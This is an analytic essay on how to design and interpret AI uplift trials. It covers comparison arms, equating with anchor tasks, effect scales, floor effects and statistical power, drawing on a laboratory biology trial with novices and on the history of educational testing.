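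Uplift studies are better with one fixed comparison alongside the moving one. A three-arm trial can provide both, with one group using the internet without AI, one using the best public model and one using the new model. All three groups attempt the same tasks in the same weeks, so readers can see both how much the new model adds to the best public one and how much AI helps in total. The drawback is that the study needs a third group of participants.

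One objection to using an internet without AI as the comparison is that it no longer exists for most people. Search engines now show AI summaries above their results. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants use Google's "Web" tab to avoid these summaries, but that does not remove AI-written web pages. People who now ask a chatbot everything may also have become worse at searching, or less patient with it. That would lower the control arm's score and raise uplift even if the model had not improved.

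These are good reasons not to describe the control arm as normal life, but weaker reasons to drop it, because it is more important for a fixed comparison to be stable than typical. Economists, for example, still measure growth using a past year's prices, even though those prices are out of date.

Researchers could also keep a copy of an open-weight model from, say, 2024 and give it to one arm of every trial. Unlike the internet, the model would stay the same from trial to trial. Researchers would still have to keep that arm from using newer models, and the comparison would leave out the uplift AI already provided by 2024. One trial comparing the old model with no AI could measure that uplift.

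### Norms that go out of date

School testers have long dealt with comparisons that change over time. A norm-referenced score shows how a pupil did relative to a group. A pupil at the 65th percentile, for example, scored better than 65% of the group. A criterion-referenced score compares the pupil with a fixed standard, as a driving test does. Uplift resembles a norm-referenced score because it describes one group relative to another. The AI arm's success rate is criterion-referenced, provided that the task and the standard for passing it stay the same.

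In the 1980s, American primary schools relied heavily on norm-referenced tests from commercial publishers. John Jacob Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, noticed that his state scored above the national norm despite poor results on most measures of education, and he wondered which states could be below it. Cannell (1987), in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, reported that none of the 50 states was below the norm, at least at primary level. Of the 3,503 school districts for which he had results, 82% were above it. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average.

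The arithmetic was possible because the tests compared pupils with a norm group that had taken the test years earlier, not with each other. Most publishers replaced that group only every eight to ten years. West Virginia's third graders had recently scored lowest in mathematics among states that gave all their pupils the same test, but their official result was the 54th percentile of a group tested in 1981.

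Publishers said pupils had improved since then. According to Education Week (1988), one publisher credited government programmes for basic skills and disadvantaged children. But Cannell thought the norms had been too low from the start, since states beat them even in a test's first year, and that schools were teaching the questions. When Washington, D.C. replaced a 17-year-old test with a five-year-old one in 1986, its primary school scores fell by 20 percentile points.

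That fall does not settle the argument, because the new test had both newer norms and unfamiliar questions. Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990) followed up Cannell's claim in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*. They concluded that the gains of the late 1980s were partly spurious, and that the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a separate government survey of what pupils know, did not support them. Old norms were only one of the causes later listed in *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)* (Linn, 2001), along with using the same questions year after year, excluding some pupils and teaching narrowly to the test.

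Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, found a way to separate the causes. They studied a large, poor city district that had switched to a newer test after 1986. The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is average for a pupil seven months into third grade. The typical school's mathematics score was 4.25 in the old test's last year, fell to 3.7 on the new test, and rose to 4.3 by 1990.

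In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 third graders in 36 schools. The typical school scored 3.83, four months lower than in 1986, although the district's own figures looked like a recovery. Newer norms could not explain the fall, because the test and the norms were the same as in 1986. The pupils' backgrounds had barely changed on average. The pupils also did not seem to be making less effort on a test that did not count, because they did about as well on the researchers' second version of the district's current test as on the official one. Pupils had apparently become better at whichever test their teachers were preparing them for.

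An uplift study can go wrong in the same two ways as these norms. An old control arm, like an old norm group, can exaggerate the gain. Suppose novices without AI scored 5% in 2023 but would score 8% today because better instructions are online. Comparing today's AI arm, at 20%, with the 2023 result gives an uplift of 15 points, when AI accounts for only 12. But updating the comparison every year, or comparing each model with the previous one, hides progress. If publishers had drawn a new norm group annually, the national average would have stayed at the 50th percentile however much pupils learned.

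NAEP deals with this by running two assessments. The main assessment changes as teaching changes. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction notes that updating a test this way reduces its ability to measure change over time. The long-term trend assessment has used largely the same content since 1971 for reading and 1973 for mathematics. NAEP warns against comparing results from the two directly, although the patterns over time can be informative.

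Even the long-term test eventually needed an update, and NAEP ran a "bridge study" to check that results from the old and new versions were comparable. A white paper for the National Assessment Governing Board set out arguments for continuing the long-term test, dropping it or blending it with the main assessment.

The equivalent for AI would be a small trial repeated every year or so with the same tasks, training and control condition, alongside larger trials that keep up with the latest products. The repeated trial would cost far more than rerunning a set of questions on a new model, because each round needs new participants. It could be worth the money for governments, which need to follow total uplift over several years, but a single developer has less reason to pay for it.

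### Linking trials with shared tasks

Researchers cannot always repeat the same trial, because tasks leak or become too easy. Equating instead puts the results of different tests on one scale, often by using shared anchor questions. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 5 Scores, Scales, and Norms* describes how an American testing programme gave third and fourth graders some of the same questions and used these to place the two grades on a common scale.

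This example uses invented results from two uplift trials a year apart. Each trial has its own tasks plus a shared set of anchor tasks.

| Trial | Anchors without AI | Anchors with AI | Other tasks without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| 2027 | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The 2027 control arm did better than the 2026 control arm on the anchor tasks, by about 0.54 in log-odds, so its members were more able. Yet the two arms did equally well on their other tasks, so the new tasks must have been harder than the old ones by about the same amount. The 2026 participants would have succeeded on only about 6% of the new tasks.

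The anchors also allow a direct comparison of uplift between the two years. AI added 0.77 to the log-odds on these tasks in 2026 and 1.25 in 2027, so its effect grew by 0.48.

Researchers have to estimate the change in participants' ability from the control arms alone. If they included the AI arms, they would mistake some of the model's improvement for an improvement in the participants, and remove it when they adjusted for ability. They also cannot assume that AI helps as much with the new tasks as with the anchors.

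Anchors can fail in several ways, and a leak is probably the most likely. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, note that AI benchmark scores mix capability with memorisation of test items. If an anchor task gets into a model's training data, only the AI arm improves, so uplift appears to grow. If the answer is on an ordinary website, both arms may find it. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers to Humanity's Last Exam early for this reason. For LAB-Bench, where fewer questions had leaked, they asked participants not to look at the answers.

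An anchor can also become obsolete. Once nearly everyone with AI completes it, it can no longer measure the improvement from a better model. Outside changes can make one task easier but not the others, such as when a new website explains the step where people used to get stuck. Testers look for this by checking for differential item functioning, where people of equal overall ability have different chances of answering a particular question correctly. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF methods to evaluate the validity of score gains*, tried applying the idea to changes over time by comparing states with large and small gains in NAEP mathematics between 1990 and 2000.

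An uplift trial has much less data for such checks. If 55 people in each year's control arm attempt an anchor and about 30% succeed, the standard error of the change in its difficulty is about 0.4 in log-odds. Only a shift of about 0.8 or more would stand out from chance variation, and that is larger than the growth in uplift in the example above.

Faulty questions in an anchor also distort every later comparison that uses it. Truong and colleagues describe errors in about 8.8% of GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems for AI models. The marking sometimes accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Removing the faulty problems moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among eleven models.

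Several varied anchors are therefore safer than one, and researchers should check them carefully and keep them secret. They can replace a few each year, so that each trial still shares some anchors with the last. But errors build up over the years. If each yearly link has a standard error of 0.2, a comparison across five links has a standard error of about 0.45. Researchers could check the whole chain by repeating some of the original anchors after five years, as Koretz and colleagues repeated the old school test.

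### Testing the same people twice

Another option is to compare the same people before and after they get AI. This needs no second group, and differences in ability between people matter less. But people also improve with practice. Suppose their success rate rises from 20% on a first task without AI to 35% on a similar task with it. If a separate group that never had AI rises from 20% to 30%, then AI accounts for only 5 of the 15 percentage points.

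Recruiting people because they did badly on the first test makes the problem worse, since some of them were just unlucky and will tend to score higher next time without any help.

In a crossover design, everyone works under both conditions, but half start with AI and half without. Amazon's uplift study had a crossover group. Suppose again that AI adds 5 points and practice adds 10. People who get AI second improve by 15 points. People who get it first lose the 5 points from AI but gain 10 from practice, so they improve by 5. Half the difference between the two improvements is 5 points, which is the effect of AI. Practice cancels out because it adds the same amount to both groups.

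Carry-over distorts the calculation. If what people learn from the AI raises their later scores by 4 points, those who start with AI improve by 9 points instead of 5, and the estimated effect falls from 5 points to 3. A crossover design is therefore best suited to short tasks that teach little.

Testing people twice also tempts researchers to calculate each person's gain and ask who benefited most. Gain scores are usually less reliable than the scores they come from. If both tests have reliability r and equal spread, and the correlation between them is c, then:

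reliability of the gain = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.7, the gain from one to the other has a reliability of only 0.33. Subtracting the scores removes the person's stable ability, which is much of what the tests share, but leaves the errors from both. In *How We Should Measure "Change"* (1970), Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby advised researchers to avoid gain scores in most cases and to frame their questions in other ways.

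Their warning matters most for conclusions about individuals, such as claims that certain participants are unusually good at using AI. An average gain can be precise even when individual gain scores are unreliable. If AI helped everyone by exactly the same amount, all the differences between gain scores would be error, so the scores would have a reliability of zero, but their average would still be a good estimate of the uplift.

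In a trial with separate arms, a pre-test is best used as a covariate. Researchers test everyone before assigning them to arms, then use the scores to predict how each person would have done without the intervention. Adjusting for these predictions reduces the chance differences between arms. If c is the correlation between pre-test and final scores, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated uplift by 1 − c², compared with ignoring the pre-test. Using simple gain scores (final score minus pre-test score) instead multiplies it by 2(1 − c).

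If pre-test and post-test scores have a correlation of 0.7, using the pre-test as a covariate multiplies the variance of the estimate by 0.51, and subtracting it from the post-test multiplies the variance by 0.60. A trial of 110 people with the covariate is then about as precise as one of 216 without a pre-test. If the correlation is 0.3, the multipliers are 0.91 and 1.40, so subtracting the pre-test gives a less precise estimate than ignoring it.

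The correlation between the pre-test and the main task may well be low for laboratory work. In Shavelson's study of school science, a single practical task had a reliability of 0.15, which is also roughly the correlation to expect between two such tasks. At that correlation, a pre-test with one practical task would reduce the variance by about 2%, which hardly justifies a day in the laboratory. Many short questions about relevant knowledge and skill with AI might predict performance better and take less time. The questions should not resemble the main task so closely that they teach people how to do it.

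### Points, ratios and odds

After choosing a comparison, researchers still have to decide how to express the result. Zhang and colleagues estimated that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Taking the figures as exactly 5% and 17%, there are three common ways to describe the rise:

- The difference is 17 − 5, or 12 percentage points.
- The ratio is 17/5, or 3.4.
- The odds ratio is (0.17/0.83) / (0.05/0.95), or about 3.9.

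The paper reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is labelled as an odds ratio, and 4.16 makes sense only as one. A reader who took it as a plain ratio would multiply 5% by 4.16 and get 21%. An odds ratio of 4.16 raises a 5% success rate to 18%, which fits the paper's "over 17%". Rates of exactly 5% and 17% give an odds ratio of 3.9, and the small difference from 4.16 could come from rounding. If the starting rate is exactly 5%, the interval implies a success rate with AI between 12% and 27%.

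The confusion is fairly harmless here because success was rare, and for rare events the odds ratio and the plain ratio are close. At higher starting rates they separate. This table applies the same odds ratio of 4.16 to four starting points:

| Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4.1 |
| 5% | 18% | 13 points | 3.6 |
| 50% | 81% | 31 points | 1.6 |
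| 90% | 97% | 7 points | 1.1 |

A headline that AI makes people "four times more accurate" would be badly wrong for a task that half of them can already do, because their accuracy can at most double, to 100%.

Anyone estimating harm needs the difference in success rates, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. If 300 people attempt something and AI raises their chance of success by 12 percentage points, about 36 more will succeed. If AI instead raises their chance from 0.1% to 0.4%, only about one more will succeed, although the ratio is larger because the chance has increased fourfold.

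The plain ratio of success rates is easy to explain and suits a statement about one group on one task, but it is unstable when few people in the control arm succeed. If five of 50 people succeed with AI and one of 50 without, the ratio is 5. One more success in the control arm would cut the ratio to 2.5, while the difference in success rates would fall only from 8 percentage points to 6. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

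The odds ratio is the most useful scale for comparing trials whose tasks differ in difficulty, and for applying a result from an easy proxy task to a harder target. Multiplying a 50% success rate by the plain ratio of 3.4 would give 170%, whereas an odds ratio cannot produce a rate above 100%. An analyst who thinks an attacker's chance of success without AI is one in 1,000 can apply the trial's odds ratio to that figure and then convert the answer to a difference in probability. But the odds ratio may not stay the same on a harder task, so the analyst should try several values.

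An odds ratio can also shrink when researchers combine groups, even if it is the same within each group. Suppose half the participants start at a 5% success rate and half at 50%, and AI multiplies the odds of success by 4.16 in both halves. Overall success rises from 27.5% to 49.3%, which is an odds ratio of only 2.6. Both figures are correct, but 4.16 describes the effect within each half and 2.6 describes the change for the whole group. Statistical models that adjust for differences between people and questions tend to give the larger kind of figure, so comparing one trial's adjusted odds ratio with another's unadjusted one can make equal effects look different.

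Publishing the success rate in each arm avoids most of these problems, because readers can then calculate uplift on whichever scale they need. The rates should come with an interval and a clear statement of the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that requires a report to state the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the alternative and the period of the study. Under that template, a developer who found an uplift of 2 points over the best model already on the market would have to name that comparison when reporting the figure.

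## Task difficulty, scoring and statistical power

Researchers learn little from a task that almost everyone fails, however carefully they express uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices, the largest test of AI help in a physical laboratory when it was published. Only nine people completed the main sequence of tasks, too few to show whether AI had made a difference.

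### A trial with 153 novices

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial near Boston between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to an arm. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet but not AI. The 77 in the AI arm could use the internet and that summer's leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters off.

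The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The last was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could make as many attempts as they liked.

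Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers collected the code-named samples and mixed those from the two arms together before handing them over. The criteria were physical, such as whether the cells were alive or the DNA had the right sequence, so nobody could gain marks by submitting a longer answer, as people with GPT-4 may have done in OpenAI's study.

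The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

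### A floor effect

The researchers had expected far more people to finish. Based on pilot work, they planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The table compares the planning figures with the actual results.

| Task | Internet arm, planned | Internet arm, actual | AI arm, planned | AI arm, actual |
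|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The plan went wrong mainly on the second and third tasks. Hong and colleagues say growing cells was much easier than expected, but their planning figure for the internet arm was only two points too low.

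A trial has a floor effect when almost everyone fails. Someone who nearly finished gets the same score as someone who never started, so the result doesn't show any help that AI gave either of them. Requiring three successes in a row makes a floor effect more likely, because the chances of the individual successes multiply. When so few people succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result, as Active Site points out.

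The few who finished also seem to have been unusually able. If success on one task were unrelated to success on another, the internet arm's three success rates would multiply to about 1.2%, or one person in 76. Five people finished, partly because participants had to succeed with cells before they could attempt the virus. Even allowing for that requirement, chance would produce fewer than two finishers. With so few capable people, the result depends heavily on which arm each of them happened to join.

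Power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. With about 75 people in each arm, this trial would have had 90% power at the planned success rates and about 76% at the forecasters' rates. Using the internet arm's actual rate, Hong and colleagues calculate 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3.

An odds ratio of 2 would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have missed this nearly two times out of three. With five successes in the internet arm, the researchers needed at least 13 in the AI arm for a significant result. To detect an odds ratio of 2 with 90% power from the 6.6% baseline, they would have needed about 440 people in each arm.

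### Choosing difficulty before the trial

Exam developers try out new questions on a sample of pupils and normally discard those that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong, because these barely distinguish one pupil from another. In the Rasch model, a question's information about a person is p(1 − p), where p is that person's chance of success. Information peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%, and is only 0.06 when p is 6.6%. A participant attempting the full laboratory sequence therefore provided about a quarter as much information as one attempting a task with even odds.

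This table shows how task difficulty affects power when AI doubles the odds of success and each arm has 76 people. The figures use the standard approximation for comparing two proportions, with a one-sided test like the trial's.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 33% | 59% |
| 50% | 67% | 68% |
| 80% | 89% | 45% |
| 95% | 97% | 20% |

Very easy tasks are as uninformative as very hard ones. A moderate effect is easiest to detect when the two arms' success rates fall on either side of 50%. This conflicts with the Los Alamos pilot's advice to look for a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish. That advice works if AI helps enormously. A trial of this size would almost certainly detect a rise in success from 5% to 50%. But a very hard task makes smaller effects difficult to detect, and a safety team may also want to know about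 those.

Researchers can't simply switch to easier tasks, because an easy task may not resemble the threat. Exam boards avoid a similar problem by including questions of varying difficulty, so that most pupils face some that are neither too hard nor too easy for them. An uplift trial could include one task that about half the control arm should complete, one that a fifth should complete, and one so hard that only a very large effect would be detectable.

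Pilots have to be large enough to place tasks on a difficulty scale. If five of ten participants succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 81%. If 20 of 40 succeed, it still runs from 34% to 66%. These errors compound when the outcome requires success on several tasks. Overestimating each of three success rates by a quarter of its true value nearly doubles the expected rate of success on all three. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or longer trials that give participants more time to finish.

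They also made changes after their trial started. On the second day they added an easier standard for the warm-up, because so few people were passing it and nobody could begin the later tasks until they passed. After the last session they cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original, because they found that the materials they had supplied limited how much anyone could produce. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts.

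The researchers made these changes before they knew who had been in which arm, so they could not have used them to hunt for a standard that favoured AI. The lower virus requirement also can't explain the floor effect, because at least as many people would have fallen below the original one.

### What partial credit recovered

Growing cells was the only core task of middling difficulty, and it produced the clearest sign of uplift. In the AI arm, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the internet arm. The p-value was 0.059, just short of significance even with a one-sided test for improvement. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, a statistically significant difference.

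Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success on the cell task was larger, at 80% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping people who stopped attending can make the arms unequal, and the researchers did not adjust the p-value for having tested several tasks.

Each of the later tasks also had a milestone, an easier target that the researchers registered before the trial. A larger share of participants with AI than without it reached the milestones for growing cells (75% against 64%), assembling DNA (29% against 24%) and measuring RNA (18% against 9%). None of these differences was statistically significant. For producing the virus, 13% of each group reached the milestone.

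The virus milestone was a poor measure of partial progress. Ten people with AI reached it, but 14 met the final standard. The milestone used a different measurement from the final test, and the researchers had since made the final test easier. A pilot can catch this problem by checking whether people who finish a task have nearly always passed its milestones first.

Because the milestones came late in each task, Hong and colleagues then divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the right ones. The completion rate was higher for people with AI than for people without it on 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was the last step in assembling DNA. In its summary, Active Site groups the steps differently and reports a higher rate with AI on 16 of 17.

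Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through. The result is closer to four tasks leaning the same way, which would happen one time in 16 if AI made no difference. Even that overstates the evidence, because the same people did all four tasks.

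Ordinal regression handles the steps better. It gives each person one score per task, the furthest step they reached, and fits this equation:

ln(P(reaching step k) / P(not reaching step k)) = aₖ + βz

The term aₖ describes how easy step k is to reach, and z is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the rest. The gain from AI, in log-odds, is β, which is the same for every step, so people help to estimate it wherever they stop. If participants were spread evenly over five levels of progress, this analysis would need about a fifth as many people to detect the same odds ratio as an analysis of a pass-or-fail outcome with a 6.6% success rate.

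Hong and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, in which researchers start with a range of plausible effects and update it with the data. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task.

They also combined the success rates from all five tasks in a hierarchical model, which estimates an effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards their average, especially where there are few successes. For a typical task of this kind, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI helps is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because the model also uses evidence from the other tasks, mostly from those where more people succeeded.

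That borrowing is reasonable if AI helps with all the tasks in roughly the same way. The participants' conversations with the models cast some doubt on this. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers about which DNA and other materials to use for the assembly task. The average also covers only five tasks, which the task-sampling formula implies is a small sample of the laboratory work an attacker might attempt.

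The laboratory trial's results still look weaker than those from tests on a computer. Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16, with an interval starting at 2.63. At a starting rate of 6.6%, the laboratory trial's risk ratio of 1.42 is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.5, and its upper limit of 2.62 to about 3, so the intervals barely overlap. The two studies had different participants and rules, but the gap fits the evidence from school science that written answers are a poor substitute for practical work.

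### Two objections to partial credit

Researchers who get a disappointing main result can keep analysing until something looks better. The trial's pooled analysis is open to this objection because it was post hoc, meaning that the researchers devised it after seeing the results, and they describe the step-by-step findings as exploratory. In their favour, they tried four versions of the pooled model and chose between them by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting, rather than by the size of the effect. The other versions gave similar pooled estimates, and the researchers reported the null result first. But nobody can know which other analyses they would have run if these had shown nothing, so the findings are better treated as predictions to test in the next trial, which could register the ordinal score as an outcome from the start.

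The more serious objection is that counting completed steps does not measure harm, because someone who completes three-quarters of a procedure has no virus. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that a well-run test can still fail to support the broader claim people draw from it. In one of her examples, a model can find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol, but this ability is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose own experiment has failed.

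Hong and colleagues reply that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible if participants stopped because they ran out of time, since an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks. It is less plausible if they stopped at an obstacle that AI did not help them overcome.

The results of the DNA assembly task suggest the second explanation. In the internet arm, 18 people reached the milestone and 14 finished. In the AI arm, 22 reached it and 12 finished. At the internet arm's completion rate, about 17 people in the AI arm would have finished. The numbers are small enough that the shortfall could be due to chance, but they show how a lead in the early steps can disappear by the end. They also fit poorly with the ordinal regression's assumption that AI helps equally at every step.

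Some early steps also reward speed more than skill. The trial gave credit for requesting materials, even the wrong ones. People with AI made their first requests sooner, but the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates. In Messick's terms, a step like this introduces construct-irrelevant variance that favours the AI arm.

Partial credit is therefore good evidence about where AI helps and whether a model deserves closer attention, but an estimate of harm should still be based on completed tasks. Reporting both takes little extra effort because the same participants supply both scores.

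### Crediting people for the wrong materials

The quality of a step score also depends on the rule for awarding it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the trial's records to find out why people with AI had failed to assemble the DNA. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them, then do the work at the bench.

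Under the original scoring, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (about 21%) succeeded at the practical work, so novices' lack of hands-on skill looked like the main barrier.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Exam questions that ask pupils to tick every correct answer have the same problem. A pupil who ticks all the boxes has included the correct answers without showing any knowledge of which ones they are.

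The SecureBio and RAND researchers therefore checked participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong combination, including the four the original scoring had already marked wrong. Another four had the right combination but used the wrong method. This left 29 people with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

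| Stage in the AI arm | Original scoring | Scoring from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the bench | 21% | 41% |

Judging by the notebooks, the practical work looks about half as great a barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that success at the bench could have been "as high as" 41%, because nobody knows how the people with the wrong materials would have done with the right ones, and they may have been less careful workers in general. With only 29 people, chance alone would also allow a rate between about 26% and 59%.

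Better models could have made a larger difference under the new scoring than under the original. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the internet arm in the actual trial. This calculation is optimistic, but under the original scoring, perfect advice would have added only about one success.

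The notebook figures describe only the AI arm, so they do not provide a new estimate of uplift. People without AI may also have requested too many pieces or used the wrong ones, and researchers would have to score both arms from the notebooks to learn whether AI affected the chance of a workable choice. Rescoring could change the step-by-step results, because requesting the right materials was one of the 22 steps, but not the result for the whole task, since sequencing had already established whose DNA was right. If chatbots encouraged people to order everything that might be useful, the original rule would have overstated how well the AI arm did on that step.

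Researchers can avoid most of this by scoring what participants do rather than what they ask for, and by requiring an exact choice. They can also write the scoring rule before the trial and have two people apply it to pilot notebooks. Disagreements will usually show where the rule is too generous.

### How unreliable scores shrink an effect

Error in scores can also make uplift look smaller. Education researchers often report an effect in standard deviations, so that they can compare tests with different marking scales. Gilbert (2025), in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, explains what happens to such an effect when the scores are unreliable:

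observed effect = true effect × √reliability

Suppose AI raises scores by 5 points on a test where people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations. If the test has a reliability of 0.6, random error raises the standard deviation of the observed scores to about 12.9. The average gain is still 5 points, but dividing it by 12.9 gives an effect of only 0.39. Adding participants does not correct this, because it does not reduce the random error in each person's score. On a practical task with a reliability of 0.15, the figure from Shavelson's science study, a true effect of 0.5 would appear as 0.19.

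In simulated trials with 500 people and ten questions, Gilbert found that dividing the observed effect by the square root of the reliability removed this bias. The correction mattered much more than whether some questions got extra weight, which has been debated more. He also analysed ten real measurements from randomized trials, with reliability ranging from 0.43 to 0.95. A true effect of 0.5 would appear as 0.33 at the lowest reliability and 0.49 at the highest.

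A long computer quiz is usually more reliable than a single laboratory task, so AI may appear to help more with the quiz even if its true effect on both is the same. A reader comparing uplift studies could easily mistake this gap for a real difference.

Percentage points avoid the problem of a stretched unit, but errors in pass-or-fail grading still shrink the measured uplift. Suppose 20% of people truly succeed without AI and 40% with it, and graders wrongly fail 10% of the successes and wrongly pass 10% of the failures. They will record success rates of 26% and 42%, an uplift of 16 points instead of 20. This is a good reason to use physical criteria where possible, as the laboratory trial did.

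Gilbert also points out that a total score can hide effects that differ from question to question. In the usual models, a treatment raises people's ability, which in turn raises their scores on every question. But AI's help varies from task to task, so the total effect depends on which tasks the researchers include.

In the laboratory trial, AI raised success by about 14 percentage points for growing cells and lowered it by 3 for assembling DNA. The average over all five tasks, a gain of 5 points, describes neither result well. Publishing results for each task lets readers see this and give more weight to the tasks that matter most for the threat. But results for single tasks are noisy. The 16-point gap between cells and DNA is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The participants' conversations with the models show good advice on one task and bad advice on the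 other, which makes a real difference more believable.

### Planning the next trial

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published five lessons from a researcher who helped run the trial. He values the trial partly because it measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Future researchers can use that baseline to decide how many participants they need. He gives the example of a later trial finding an uplift of 15 percentage points. A repeat with 76 people in each arm would have about an 87% chance of detecting a rise of that size from the 6.6% baseline, provided it kept the same time limit, materials and standards.

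He also recommends registering forecasts before a trial. Several people lowered their estimates of current risk after this trial because they had committed to forecasts that proved too high. The trial had low power, so it is a weak reason to lower those estimates if they had forecast the effect of AI. It is a better reason if they had forecast how many novices could do the work at all, since both arms fell far below the prediction.

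Timing is harder to fix because companies usually have at most a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes running separate trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests of each model can be trusted. This approach would work only for models whose developers can still tighten safeguards after release.

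The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial also took four people more than a year, and the researcher considers skilled staff a tighter constraint than money. He adds that once participants are in place, letting them use another model is straightforward, although measuring that model's separate effect would require another trial arm.

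Trials may also underestimate what people could do with the same models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. People in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. Heavier use may have helped, but participants may also have used the models more because they were stuck, which is another reason to assign practice at random.

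METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since building and testing them takes months. It recommends that researchers start piloting studies now for threats that novices cannot represent, such as a team of experts designing something new. Success is harder to define for such work, and experts are harder to recruit. The pilots will need to measure how often experts succeed without AI, because a wrong guess about novices' unaided success rate left the novice trial with so little power.

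## Low effort, cheating and interested parties

When few participants finish a task, the task may be too hard, or the participants may not have tried very hard. In schools, low effort is mainly a problem in low-stakes tests, whose results do not affect the pupils who take them, although they may affect a school's funding. An uplift study is also a low-stakes test for most participants, because they are paid whether or not they succeed.

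### How much effort changes scores

Wise and DeMars (2005), in *Low examinee effort in low-stakes assessment*, combined earlier research and found that unmotivated students scored 0.59 standard deviations lower on average than motivated ones. That gap puts the average unmotivated student at about the 28th percentile of the motivated group. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* treats low effort as a source of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

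Computers can detect some low effort by timing each answer. Response time effort is the share of questions on which a person took long enough to have tried. Someone who answers six of 40 questions faster than anyone could read them has a response time effort of 34/40, or 0.85. In *Changes in rapid-guessing behavior over a series of assessments* (2007), university students took eight tests over four weeks and earned course points for completing them, regardless of their scores. Students tried harder and scored higher on a test when they took it in the first week rather than the fourth. The difference in scores shrank when the scoring took rapid guesses into account. Volunteers who spend eight weeks in a laboratory may also try less hard as the study goes on.

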